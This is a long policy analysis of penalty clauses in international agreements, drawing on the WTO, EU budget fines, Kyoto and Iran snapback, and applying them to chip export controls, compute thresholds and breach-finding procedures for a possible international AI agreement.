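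The same arithmetic gives a simple version of Rosendorff and Milner's result on escape clauses. Suppose findings are accurate, as in the third row, so cheating costs a party about 31 more than complying, before counting its gain from the breach. In one bad year that gain rises from 20 to 40, and the party cheats. If it could instead buy a year's exemption for 25, it would do so in the bad year and comply in normal years. At a price of 15 it would buy the exemption every year, and at 35 it would cheat in the bad year.

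### Trade rulings after 1995

The World Trade Organization (WTO) is the longest-running test of a reversed voting rule. Under its predecessor, the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), members adopted dispute panel rulings by consensus, so the losing government could block a ruling against itself. Since 1995 a ruling has taken effect unless every member, including the winner, agrees to reject it. The same rule covers permission to retaliate. Downs and colleagues report that GATT members had used sanctions only once, and argue that governments would not have accepted the WTO's more demanding trade rules without the stronger enforcement.

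The penalty itself is mild. If the loser doesn't comply within a reasonable period, the winner may withdraw trade concessions equal to the harm it is suffering. By Downs and colleagues' reasoning, the penalty should exceed what the violator gains, which may be much more than the harm to one trading partner. But the mildness probably helped governments accept such an automatic system, which handled hundreds of disputes over more than two decades.

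The weak point was staffing. Losing governments could appeal to the Appellate Body, which needed three judges for each case, and members still appointed judges by ordinary consensus. The United States blocked appointments until, in December 2019, only one judge remained. Since a ruling cannot take effect while an appeal is pending, a losing government can block it by appealing to a body that cannot hear the case. The United States did this in January 2023, after panels had ruled against its tariffs on steel and aluminium, and so regained the veto that GATT members used to have.

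American officials under three presidents complained that the judges were creating obligations no member had agreed to. In the model's terms, they thought f was too high in a system where r was close to 1. Other governments suspected that Washington just disliked losing, and there is no neutral way to count false findings when the dispute is about what the rules mean. But American dissatisfaction mattered more because the rulings were so hard to avoid. Under the old rules, the United States could have blocked an unwelcome ruling and left the rest of the system alone.

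Russia and China could not stop UN sanctions on Iran from returning in 2025, but they could stop the UN from staffing the panel that would have monitored the sanctions. This looks similar to what happened at the WTO, where the US blocked appointments to the appeals body. In 2020 the EU, China and other members set up their own arbitration for appeals, which binds only the governments that join.

### Budget fines that nobody proposed

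The EU reversed its voting rule for fining members that run excessive budget deficits. In 2003 its finance ministers declined to take the next step toward sanctions against France and Germany, which had both exceeded the deficit limit of 3 percent of GDP. After the debt crisis that began in 2009, the EU changed the rule for countries that use the euro. From 2011, a fine recommended by the European Commission would take effect unless a qualified majority of ministers rejected it within ten days.

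The first serious test came in July 2016, when ministers agreed that Spain and Portugal had not done enough to reduce their deficits. The Commission then had twenty days to recommend a fine, normally 0.2 percent of GDP, which for Spain came to about €2 billion. The rules also let it recommend a smaller fine or none if the country asked and gave reasons. Both countries asked, and the Commission recommended cancelling the fines. The ministers agreed in August.

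The reverse vote was never used because the Commission, which had to start the process, preferred not to. It had respectable reasons, since a fine would have made both deficits larger and Spain had just held its second inconclusive election in six months. As Schelling describes, carrying out a threat that has already failed hurts everyone. The 2011 reform had removed the ministers' temptation to bargain, but the Commission could still be tempted.

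Spain had paid a different fine a year earlier, of about €19 million, because officials in the region of Valencia had misreported its deficit. That fine was about a hundredth of the size and punished a narrower offence than failed economic policy. When the EU rewrote its budget rules in 2024, it reduced the fine for excessive deficits to at most 0.05 percent of GDP every six months, in the hope that a smaller penalty would be easier to use.

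### Kyoto's penalty rate

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997, which limited the greenhouse gas emissions of industrialised countries, had a more automatic penalty. Its members later adopted rules that required a country exceeding its limit for 2008 to 2012 to make up 1.3 times the excess in the next period. A country that emitted 100 million tonnes too much would lose 130 million tonnes of its next allowance. A panel of experts applied the rule without a vote of the members.

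Countries could avoid the formula's penalty entirely. Each country negotiated its own allowance for the next period, so one that expected a deduction of 130 million tonnes could hold out for an allowance 130 million tonnes larger. A country without a limit in the next period would lose nothing, and Japan and Russia both declined to take one.

Canada had promised to cut its emissions to 6 percent below the 1990 level, but they rose instead. In December 2011 it announced that it would leave the Kyoto Protocol, and the withdrawal took effect a year later, before anyone had established whether it had complied for the period. The environment minister, Peter Kent, said that staying in would have meant spending about $14 billion on other countries' emission credits. That was his estimate of the cost of complying, so the 1.3 penalty rate was probably a minor consideration. Canada had more to gain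 by leaving than by cheating, a possibility the model leaves out.

The same panel had more success with a smaller penalty. It suspended several countries, including Greece in 2008 and Bulgaria in 2010, from trading emission allowances because their emissions records were inadequate. They regained the right to trade after improving their records. Experts could check the records without predicting any country's future limits, and the countries wanted to trade.

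### Six years of Iranian breaches

Iran did not begin to exceed the JCPOA's limits until more than a year after the United States left. This is weak evidence that snapback deterred it while the deal was working, because Iran was also receiving sanctions relief until 2018. It then spent a year trying to get European governments to replace what it had lost. When they failed, it stopped complying, although the E3 could have triggered snapback at any time. The benefits of the deal seem to have influenced Iran more than the penalty did.

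The American exit weakened deterrence by removing most of Iran's benefit from the agreement and by shrinking the remaining penalty, since American sanctions were already keeping most businesses away. Suppose that in the model the return of UN sanctions would have been a penalty of 60 if Iran were trading freely, but only 15 on top of American sanctions. Even if it were certain, a penalty of 15 would not outweigh a gain of 20. Iran announced most of its breaches itself, so detection was not the problem.

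The threat was nevertheless too large for the E3 to use comfortably. Iran breached the limits gradually. In July 2019 it exceeded the cap on its uranium stockpile and then enriched slightly above 3.67 percent. It resumed enrichment at Fordow that November and reached 20 percent in January 2021 and 60 percent that April. Schelling had described this tactic, writing that when retaliation comes only "in the large economy size", a target can proceed in small steps and never commit the dramatic act that would provoke it. Ending the deal over about two kilograms of uranium above the cap would have looked absurd, and each later step was only a little worse than the one before.

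When the E3 filed their complaint in January 2020, Zarif threatened that Iran would leave the NPT if the matter went to the Security Council. The E3 had to take this seriously because Iran's leaving would have ended the remaining inspections. Iran did not leave the treaty in the year after the sanctions returned. This suggests the E3 may have overestimated the risk of acting, though by then the bombing had already ended most inspections and Iran had less cooperation left to withdraw.

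The penalty was too large for the E3 to use comfortably, because they feared losing the deal and the inspectors. It was also too small to deter Iran, which faced an arms embargo, renewed missile bans and a formal return to the Security Council's list of offenders. Iran did care about its standing at the UN, or it would hardly have argued so hard that the sanctions were void, but it cared more about its nuclear programme.

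The clause worked poorly as leverage until its last two months. The E3 held it in reserve while Iran's stockpile grew. Under the 2025 deadline, Iran made a concession, the short-lived Cairo arrangement on inspections. Davenport told Just Security that pressure works best with "a credible, diplomatic off-ramp", and she doubted that Iran saw the United States as a credible partner. The E3 could threaten the return of UN sanctions but could not offer relief from the American sanctions that did most of the damage.

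Snapback may have kept Iran from going further, since Iran neither built a bomb nor left the NPT while the threat was in place. But Iran has done neither since the E3 carried out the threat, and it had other reasons for caution, mainly the likelihood of an American or Israeli attack.

The clause worked almost mechanically after the notification, but everything before that was left to three governments that had good reasons to wait, so its automatic part can't be blamed for the failure to deter. Schelling's problem had moved from the Security Council to the E3, much as it had moved in the EU from the finance ministers to the Commission. A clause with defined limits and smaller penalties would have given the E3 a usable response in July 2019, when Iran was slightly over the cap and still open to inspection.

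The reaction to snapback's use, however, supports the case for brittleness. Dolzikova, who had favoured using it, could find no earlier case in which permanent members refused outright to accept the outcome of a Council vote, and she expected lasting damage to the Council's authority. The clause left Russia and China no way to block the sanctions within the rules, and they acted outside those rules. Davenport had warned that other states might see the return of sanctions as unjust so soon after Israel and the United States bombed Iran. In the model, a false finding is a factual mistake, but an accurate finding that many governments consider unfair can do similar harm.

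Using the clause earlier would have avoided some of this. In early 2021 Iran had not been bombed, the E3's complaint was only a year old, and Russia had not yet invaded Ukraine or come to depend on Iranian drones. But the Biden administration was about to open talks on reviving the deal, which would have returned Iran to its limits and lifted US sanctions. The E3 would have had to give up those talks to punish breaches that a successful agreement would have reversed.

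## Restoring chip and compute controls as a penalty

UN sanctions on Iran depended on customs officers, banks and export offices in nearly two hundred countries. An AI agreement could rely on far fewer people, because advanced AI needs specialised chips that only a few companies can make. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) counts between six and 59 manufacturers for each of the dual-use goods that nuclear exporters control, but only one to three companies for many steps in the AI supply chain. Governments could relax their chip controls in return for limits on AI development, then restore the controls if a state broke those limits.

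### What suppliers could withhold

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, July 2026), a taxonomy of enforcement measures for AI agreements, describes how concentrated the supply of chips, memory and chipmaking machines is.

| What an agreement could relax | Who supplies it | Who can restrict it today |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | Nvidia and AMD design the leading ones, and TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all advanced chips | The United States, whose licensing rules also reach foreign-made chips based on American technology |
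| High-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to AI chips | SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, Micron in the United States | The United States, and South Korea for its own firms |
| Chipmaking machines | ASML in the Netherlands is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits | The Netherlands and the United States |
| Rented cloud compute | Data-centre operators in many countries | The host governments and, since November 2026, the United States |
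| Servicing of chipmaking machines | The makers' own engineers, with their spare parts | The same governments as for the machines |
| Software updates for chips | The chip designers | The United States, whose chip rules also cover associated software |

Losing access to these goods would affect the target at different speeds. A provider can cut off rented compute within a day. A chipmaking machine without servicing runs until a part fails, and a chip without software updates keeps working but gradually becomes less secure and harder to use with new methods. Controls on chipmaking machines are the hardest to relax safely, because a factory continues making chips after the supplier stops selling to it, and its engineers keep what they have learned.

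### American rules in late 2026

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, and the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) licenses chip exports. In January 2026 BIS eased the rule for Nvidia's H200, which is two generations behind the company's best chips, and for similar processors. It replaced a presumption of denial, under which officials refuse a licence unless the applicant gives good reason to grant it, with case-by-case review.

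Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions on these shipments. A company may ship to China no more than half the quantity it ships to American customers, an independent US laboratory must test the chips, and the chips face a 25 percent tariff. The newer Blackwell chips remain off limits.

Between December 2025 and May 2026, the US administration approved nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies, according to Khaleej Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave feedback to US* (2026). Many never reached the mainland because Beijing also restricts H200 imports, to encourage its companies to buy Chinese processors. By November, about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter. That month Nvidia said it had stopped shipping these chips to China and gave no reason (The Straits Times' *Nvidia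 stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*).

National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains that Chinese companies could not buy the best American chips but apparently could rent time on them in other countries, and that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of AI chips. On 19 November 2026 BIS closed off most of this access with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that gives companies headquartered in China, or in about twenty other countries, more than a set amount of compute. They also need a licence for shipments to the four Southeast Asian countries and Brazil, unless the buyer is an American company.

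The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", or about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Data centres already above the limit have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) notes that the rule can also apply to chips already installed abroad if their owner later rents them to a Chinese company.

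Suppliers reacted well before the deadline. Within about a week, Nvidia told customers in the four Southeast Asian countries that it would not deliver advanced chips, according to Infostart's *Jensen Huang bőrdzsekije újra fénylik, de az Nvidia mozgástere egyre szűkül* (2026), which cites the Financial Times. BOL News' *China extends key mineral export relief in U.S. trade dispute* reports that South Korean and Taiwanese chipmakers suspended some shipments to Chinese customers. Some of this looks like overcompliance, since the rule requires licences for the sales but does not ban them. With so few suppliers, overcompliance makes restored controls take effect sooner than the text specifies.

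### Controls held in reserve

The United States and China already have an arrangement that keeps export controls in reserve. After Presidents Trump and Xi met in South Korea in autumn 2025, each side suspended some of its measures for about a year without repealing them. The main American measure was the Affiliates Rule, which extends the export restrictions on listed companies to any firm at least half owned by such companies. According to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026), Washington suspended the rule in exchange for China suspending its restrictions on rare earths, the metals used in magnets and electronics.

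| Measure | Suspension first due to end | Now suspended until |
|---|---|---|
| US: Affiliates Rule | 9 November 2026 | 10 January 2027 |
| China: additional rare-earth controls of October 2025 | November 2026 | 10 January 2027 |
| China: controls on exports to 16 American entities | November 2026 | Two months from 10 November 2026 |
| China: ban on sending gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States | 27 November 2026 | 27 January 2027 |

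These suspensions end on a set date, whether or not anyone has broken a promise. According to National Law Review's *BIS Affiliates Rule Suspension Extended but Uncertainty Remains* (2026), the Affiliates Rule would have resumed automatically on 10 November unless Washington acted. The American waivers of Iran sanctions worked similarly.

As the expiry dates approached, both governments extended the suspensions, though each thought the other was falling short of its commitments. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, announced a two-month extension on 23 September while complaining that China was behind on a pledge to buy American farm products (ChinaTechNews' *US, China extend trade truce to Jan 10* (2026)). BIS did not file the formal notice, *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026), until 5 November, four days before the suspension ended.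 In the six weeks between the announcement and the notice, exporters had to prepare for a rule that would probably not return.

China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures over the new American rule on rented compute, which it said violated understandings between the two presidents. China still extended the suspension of its minerals ban on 24 November, according to The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026). The suspension never covered China's ban on exports to American military users, as Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) notes, so that ban stayed in force throughout.

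This record could mean that the reserved controls worked, since neither government wanted to face the other's, or that they were too damaging to use over anything short of a complete rupture. *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, judged that restoring the rare-earth controls would have ended the truce. Both explanations are probably partly right, and a two-month extension is too short to show which matters more.

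A clearer weakness of the arrangement is that it left Washington free to impose new rules. Washington kept its promise about the Affiliates Rule, but in the same month it imposed a different rule that hurt Chinese AI companies more directly. Bessent's own department helped to write that rule, according to a BIS press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). (An executive order has American agencies write "super intelligence" for AI.) To avoid the same gap, an AI agreement would have to suspend named rules and also bar new measures of similar effect, except as a penalty under the agreement's own procedure.

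Chip controls can punish almost any state except the United States, which would also need to face a penalty under an AI agreement. The closest existing equivalent is China's suspended minerals ban, if it returned after an American breach. China produces 99 percent of the world's primary low-purity gallium, which is used in semiconductors, and about 80 percent of its natural graphite.

### The chips already delivered

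Withholding new chips does not affect the ones a state already has. Suppose a state holds 1,000,000 AI chips and receives 400,000 a year, while its stock loses 25 percent of its value each year as chips fail and newer ones outclass them. These numbers are invented, but the first is realistic. Koopmanschap and Barten cite data from the research group Epoch AI, which attributes 1.12 million chips to China without identifying the companies that own them.

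Each year's stock is 75 percent of the previous year's, plus any deliveries.

| Time since the cut-off | Stock if deliveries had continued | Stock without them | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1,031,000 | 931,000 | 10 percent |
| 1 year | 1,150,000 | 750,000 | 35 percent |
| 2 years | 1,262,500 | 562,500 | 55 percent |
| 3 years | 1,346,875 | 421,875 | 69 percent |

The penalty is barely noticeable three months after a cut-off but severe after three years. It also weakens the longer the agreement runs before the cut-off. A state cut off when it had only 200,000 chips would be 73 percent below its expected level after one year. If deliveries continued long enough, the stock would level off at 1,600,000 chips, and a state cut off then would be only 25 percent below its expected level after one year.

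A prohibited training run could finish long before then. Researchers measure training in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) is a draft agreement that would ban any run above 10²⁴ FLOP. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence. An H100 performs at most about 2 × 10¹⁵ low-precision operations a second. If developers achieve half of that, the shortest possible training times are as follows.

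| H100 chips used | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 years | About 2,000 years |
| 750 | 15 days | 42 years |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | 3 years |
| 100,000 | 3 hours | 116 days |

Real runs take longer because chips spend time waiting for data from each other. Belfield puts GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, at 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Even so, the state in the example could complete a run fifty times larger in about four months with a tenth of its chips. If its suppliers cut it off on the first day, it would still have about 909,000 chips at the end, nine times as many as the run needed. In practice the cut-off would start later, because the other parties must first detect the run and then wait out any notice period in the agreement.

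The penalty would therefore reduce what the state could do with the system afterwards, such as running it for millions of users or training a successor. That should deter a government that wants a lasting commercial or military lead. It would do much less to deter one that believed a single very capable system would decide the competition, because it would expect to have won before the shortage began.

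The table also suggests that the American limit on rented compute is too loose to enforce a strict agreement. A customer renting 750 chips stays within the limit and could cross the draft's ban threshold in about two weeks.

### Making the penalty bite sooner

The simplest remedy is to deliver chips in stages. If the state in the example could order three years' supply at once, it would hold 2,200,000 chips and stay above its normal level for more than a year after a cut-off. Quarterly batches of 100,000, each released after a satisfactory inspection, would prevent this stockpiling. Enforcers could also withhold a single batch after a minor breach, a light penalty that Resolution 2231 did not offer. Staging needs no new technology, and the American licences for H200s already cap quantities.

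Leasing would let the supplier keep ownership of the chips and demand them back. Any company could write such a contract now, but a state willing to break an arms control agreement would probably also keep leased chips. The IAEA has long had the right to recall equipment from a violator but has made little use of that right. A lease helps mainly by weakening the state's legal claim to the chips and to any repairs or updates for them.

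Hosting the chips abroad would be much more effective, because the enforcer or a third country could cut off access without entering the violator's territory. If half of the 1,000,000 chips were abroad, the state would lose 50 percent of its compute on the first day and be 67 percent below its expected level after one year, compared with 35 percent under an ordinary cut-off. The technology is ordinary cloud computing. China's own arrangements already expose some of its compute to such a penalty, since most of the H200s allotted to each Chinese company must stay outside the mainland, according to James (2026), *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*.

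The host government must cooperate, though, and it has its own interests. Companies in Malaysia and its neighbours have invested billions of dollars in data centres to serve Chinese customers, and the American rule put those investments at risk. BIS is threatening import restrictions and other penalties against countries that tolerate evasion. An agreement could make hosts more willing to cooperate by protecting their existing contracts or compensating them. No state would put its most sensitive military work in a foreign data centre, so hosting can cover only part of a state's compute.

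The most ambitious idea builds the licence into the chip. The chip's internal software would require a signed permit covering a limited period or amount of computation, and the chip would stop working when the permit ran out. The permit could be loaded without an internet connection. Suppose every new chip needed a fresh permit every 90 days. In the example, chips delivered under this system would make up 69 percent of the stock after three years. A violator denied new permits at that point would lose that share of its compute within 90 days. An ordinary cut-off would take three years to cause the same loss. The penalty would interrupt the 116-day run in the table if the enforcers noticed the run early, but not the 28-hour run.

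Hardware licences are still research designs. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals for AI agreements, of which three include this kind of offline licensing and four include a remote kill switch. Scher and colleagues expect their coalition to have to develop tamper-resistant mechanisms, and would give inspectors continuous physical access to the chips in the meantime. A state could keep using older chips, which lack the necessary security. It could also try to break the protection on chips that have it, and would have physical possession of them for years while it tried.

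Trust is the larger obstacle, because a permit system gives a foreign government or company the power to switch off a country's AI. A mistaken finding, or a hacker who obtained the signing keys, could also shut it down. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged back doors in a chip designed for the Chinese market, though Nvidia denied there were any. Beijing would hardly accept an acknowledged back door unless American data centres were subject to the same controls.

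### Dependence and self-supply

All of these measures work by keeping the target dependent, which gives it a reason to build its own supply. If the state's own factories came to make half of the 400,000 chips it receives each year, a cut-off would have half its original effect, leaving the state 17 percent below its expected level after one year and 34 percent after three.

When H200s began arriving in China in August 2026, James thought they had come too late for Nvidia because domestic chips had taken over the Chinese market. Beijing was holding back American chips that Washington had approved, so an American threat to withhold them would have carried little weight. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has long argued that the United States should sell China more chips to keep it dependent on American technology. He may have been right about dependence, but it gives an enforcer leverage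 only if the enforcer is prepared to cut off supply, and each cut-off makes the next one less effective. American controls cannot be the only reason China turned to domestic chips, since it wanted its own chip industry well before 2022.

An agreement could limit this problem by relaxing controls on rented compute first, then on finished chips, and on chipmaking machines last or not at all. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody can currently build a secret factory for frontier AI chips, because such factories are too large and complex. While the machines stay restricted, a state's own chip supply grows slowly, so the threat to withhold chips remains effective. China would object that this made its inferiority permanent, and would probably ask for the machines first. The parties might agree to let China build factories if monitors tracked every chip made there.

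### Chip transfers in proposals for AI agreements

The proposals cover who should receive chips in more detail than what happens when a recipient breaks the rules. Under Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement, which is modelled on the NPT, states could import the most advanced chips only if an international agency had certified their regulation of frontier AI. A state that lost its certificate would lose these imports fairly automatically, without a separate vote on sanctions, but it would keep the chips it already had. The plan starts with a chip registry, followed by audits and, only later, security features on the chips themselves.

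The draft by Scher and colleagues covers existing chips as well as new ones. It prohibits anyone from keeping more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. On the timings above, a group with 16 chips would need two years to cross the ban threshold. Members would also control exports of chips and of the inputs for making them, and officials would review proposed transfers under a presumption of approval or denial.

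Changing the presumption for chip export licences would be a convenient penalty. Orders from a member in good standing would be presumed approved, and a formal finding of breach would switch the presumption to denial until the member had remedied the breach. Officials could still license chips for a hospital, say, without amending the agreement. But a government that didn't want to punish an ally could license everything as an exception. A clause could limit this by capping the total number of chips that exceptions may cover.

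Koopmanschap and Barten leave penalties out of their taxonomy, but they describe the controls that a penalty would need. These controls track every new chip from the factory to a monitored facility, deny by default any transfer of chips or chipmaking machines to anyone outside the system, and halt production at any factory that inspectors cannot track. If monitoring of a facility fails, its operator can cut the power to all the chips inside. Such a shutdown could stop a training run already under way, as could a remote kill switch in the chips. But cutting the power to a facility on the violator's territory works only if the violator allows it.

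In their comparison, three of the eight proposals include export controls on AI chips and two include controls on chipmaking equipment, but only the draft by Scher and colleagues restricts cloud access for states outside the agreement. US controls on China also left cloud access open, and Chinese companies rented chips that way for years before BIS wrote the November 2026 rule.

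## Who should decide that an AI agreement has been broken

If governments relax chip controls under an AI agreement, somebody has to decide when a breach justifies restoring them, and governments have not settled who. No international agreement on AI appears to include an agreed penalty, and the United States and China, whose consent matters most, have only begun to talk.

### What governments have agreed so far

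In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and set up a channel for incidents. Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other. The official summaries also differ on the timing of the next exchange. According to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the White House said it would occur "by November 2026" and China's State Council said "in November 2026". The difference is harmless in a schedule of talks, but in a penalty clause a few days can decide whether a right has expired.

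The US-China AI dialogue is part of the two countries' trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the first round, and UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* gives 27 November as the date of the second. Because the same officials also negotiate tariffs and farm purchases, they could put together a penalty quickly, but they could also drop one in exchange for soybean purchases.

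Bessent's modest aims for the dialogue were to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and to have each side alert the other to serious incidents (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). A government could clearly break only the promise to send alerts, and nobody has defined when an alert is due.

Presidents Trump and Xi went slightly further in Shenzhen on 19 November, when they agreed that humans should stay in control of military AI. The public knows this from Bessent, who described the agreement in two ways in one television interview. He first said humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, then that no "major military operation" should start without a person involved (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). An automated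 gun that shoots down an incoming missile would break the first rule but probably not the second. No written statement from the talks contains either version (VOA, *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*), and neither side has explained how the agreement will work (Udinmwen 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

The Council of Europe's framework convention on AI, which governments began signing in September 2024, is binding, but it contains no sanctions and requires parties to settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means. It also lets them exempt activities that protect national security, which would probably include the most worrying projects.

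### Six possible trigger-holders

Suppose an agreement limits the size of AI training runs, and chip suppliers restore their controls against a state that exceeds the limit. Drafters could give at least six kinds of actor the power to trigger that penalty.

| Who starts the penalty | Speed | False alarms | Capture by a rival | If the violator is a trigger-holder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any party | Days | Many | Easy, because the rival can be the accuser | It can accuse its accusers |
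| A named group of states | Days, or years if they hesitate | Fewer | One bloc controls enforcement | Its partners must punish an ally |
| A technical agency | Weeks or months | Few, if inspectors have access | Through staff and budgets | Does not arise, though the violator can shut inspectors out |
| A council by supermajority | Months, or never | Few | A minority can protect a friend | Its allies block the vote |
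| A council under reverse voting | A fixed number of days after a complaint | Many, unless somebody screens complaints | A rival with a veto can impose penalties alone | It cannot save itself, but can keep penalties on others |
| A measured threshold with no human decision | Hours | Every faulty sensor | Whoever builds or hacks the sensors | It can tamper with the sensors on its own territory |

If any party can declare a breach, a violator cannot rely on its friends to protect it by staying silent. False complaints also become more likely. If thirty governments hold this right and each independently has a 1 percent chance per year of making a mistaken or malicious complaint, the chance of at least one such complaint in a year is about 26 percent. The United States and China, which already suspect each other, would both hold this right.

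A named group might consist of the countries that supply chips and chipmaking machines, since they would have to carry out the penalty anyway. It would not necessarily follow the United States. The Dutch foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, said in November 2026 that export controls were for his own country to decide, and he opposed an American bill to tighten limits on chipmaking machines for China (El Balad's *الصين وهولندا تتفقان على تعزيز التعاون الدولي لتنظيم الاستخدام العسكري للذكاء الاصطناعي*). China would object because it supplies few of these goods and would be outside the group.

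A technical agency would have the best evidence and the smallest stake in the result. But governments have never let IAEA or OPCW inspectors trigger sanctions on their own, and an inspector whose report automatically cut off a country's chip supply would face enormous pressure over every sentence. Trump told the Shenzhen summit that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation", according to VOA. China sounds more open to an agency, since its joint statement with the Netherlands backed multilateral rules for military AI and a role for the UN. But China also joined Russia in vetoing the panel that would have monitored sanctions on Iran, so it probably would not want inspectors who could act against it.

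If a council of fifteen needs ten votes to impose a penalty, any six members can protect a violator, but if penalties take effect unless ten members vote to stop them, any six can have an innocent state punished. If great powers have a veto, any one of them can do either alone.

Removing human decisions altogether risks wrongful penalties, even for things a machine can count. If 500 data centres each had a monitoring device that gave one false reading every twenty years, the system would wrongly penalise somebody about 25 times a year. Automatic triggers are safer for routine administrative facts, such as whether a state has filed its chip inventory on time, and for small penalties that suppliers can reverse within days.

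The six options can also work together. A party could bring the complaint, an agency could supply the evidence, and a council could have a limited time to stop the penalty. A false accuser would then need the agency's support, and a violator's allies would need a large majority of the council.

### Why a breach is hard to prove

Inspectors can find uranium particles years later, as they did at undeclared sites in Iran. The evidence from a training run is a file and some logs, which are easier to hide or destroy. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, fits on a portable drive, and its owner can delete the logs in a few minutes.

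How easily a run can be detected depends heavily on its size. Assuming an H100 chip delivers about 10¹⁵ operations a second in practice, finishing a run in 90 days would take about one chip for every 7.8 × 10²¹ operations. Each chip draws about 1.3 kilowatts, including its share of the server but not cooling.

| Size of run | H100 chips needed | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | About 130 | 0.17 megawatts |
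| 10²⁵ FLOP | About 1,300 | 1.7 megawatts |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | About 130,000 | 170 megawatts |

Satellites and electricity records would probably reveal the last of these, but the first draws only about as much power as an office building. A stricter limit therefore makes the agreement safer but violations harder to prove. Scher and colleagues chose 10²⁴ FLOP because nobody knows how large a run must be to produce something dangerous. Several ordinary models of 2025 exceed that limit, including, by their estimates, the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 × 10²⁴ and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B at about 5 × 10²⁴. They also expect better algorithms to make systems trained at the limit more capable over time, so a run that looked trivial when the parties signed might matter later.

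The same chips can run existing models, which Scher and colleagues would allow, or train new ones. Monitors therefore need to know what the chips are doing as well as where they are. A developer could also train a model in three stages, each just below the limit, and claim to have done three legal runs, so the agreement would have to count all the computation used to train a finished model, including any used to train an earlier model it started from.

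Inspectors could check large sites by sampling. In 2023 the researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips should occasionally record a trace of the model they are training, for inspectors to compare with what the developer declared. If a state uses 10,000 of its 1,000,000 chips for a secret run, a random sample of 300 chips has a 95 percent chance of including at least one. If it uses only 130, inspectors need a sample of about 23,000 for the same chance. Sampling also covers only the chips inspectors know about.

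A state can open every site it has declared and still be unable to prove that it has no undeclared chips. Iraq was asked for the same kind of proof about weapons it turned out not to have. Scher and colleagues propose searching for hidden chips with supply-chain records, power consumption data, whistleblowers, challenge inspections and national intelligence services. The American and Chinese services would probably find the most. But a government often cannot publish intelligence without exposing its source, so other governments would often have to take its accusation on trust.

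A company that has done nothing wrong may resist foreign inspectors just as a guilty one would, because its code and models may be worth billions of dollars. Scher and colleagues list leaks of sensitive information among the costs of their own plan. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Mauricio Baker and colleagues look for ways to check compliance without such leaks. They describe six largely independent layers of verification, including security features inside chips, separate devices attached to them, and mechanisms that rely on people, such as whistleblower programmes. A cheat would have to defeat every layer. But they say that engineers have yet to build or stress-test many of these technologies, so an agreement signed soon would rely heavily on the human layers.

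The reliability of a finding depends on how common cheating is as well as how accurate inspectors are. Suppose 2 percent of parties cheat in a given year, and inspectors catch 60 percent of the cheats but wrongly accuse 10 percent of the honest parties. In 1,000 inspections, each covering one party for one year, 20 would involve a cheat. Inspectors would accuse 12 of these cheats and 98 of the 980 honest parties, so only about one accusation in nine would be right.

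| Procedure | Correct findings | False findings | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| One check, 10 percent false | 12 | 98 | 11 percent |
| One check, 2 percent false | 12 | 20 | 38 percent |
| 2 percent false, then a second check that confirms 80 percent of correct findings and 10 percent of false ones | 10 | 2 | 83 percent |

The second check helps this much only if its errors are independent of the first check's errors, so two teams that read the same faulty sensor would count as one check.

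Even good evidence may show only that a company broke the limit. Nuclear violators are nearly always governments, but private firms develop most advanced AI. Punishing a country just because a start-up in Texas or Shenzhen secretly trained a prohibited model would be unreasonable, but the country should be liable if it learns of the training and lets it continue.

### What the proposals provide

Scher and colleagues would give authority over their agreement to an Executive Council whose first members are the United States and China. Other states with power or leverage over AI development could join later. Scher and colleagues prefer a small council so that fewer governments have to agree to any change. A technical body would coordinate the restrictions and the checks.

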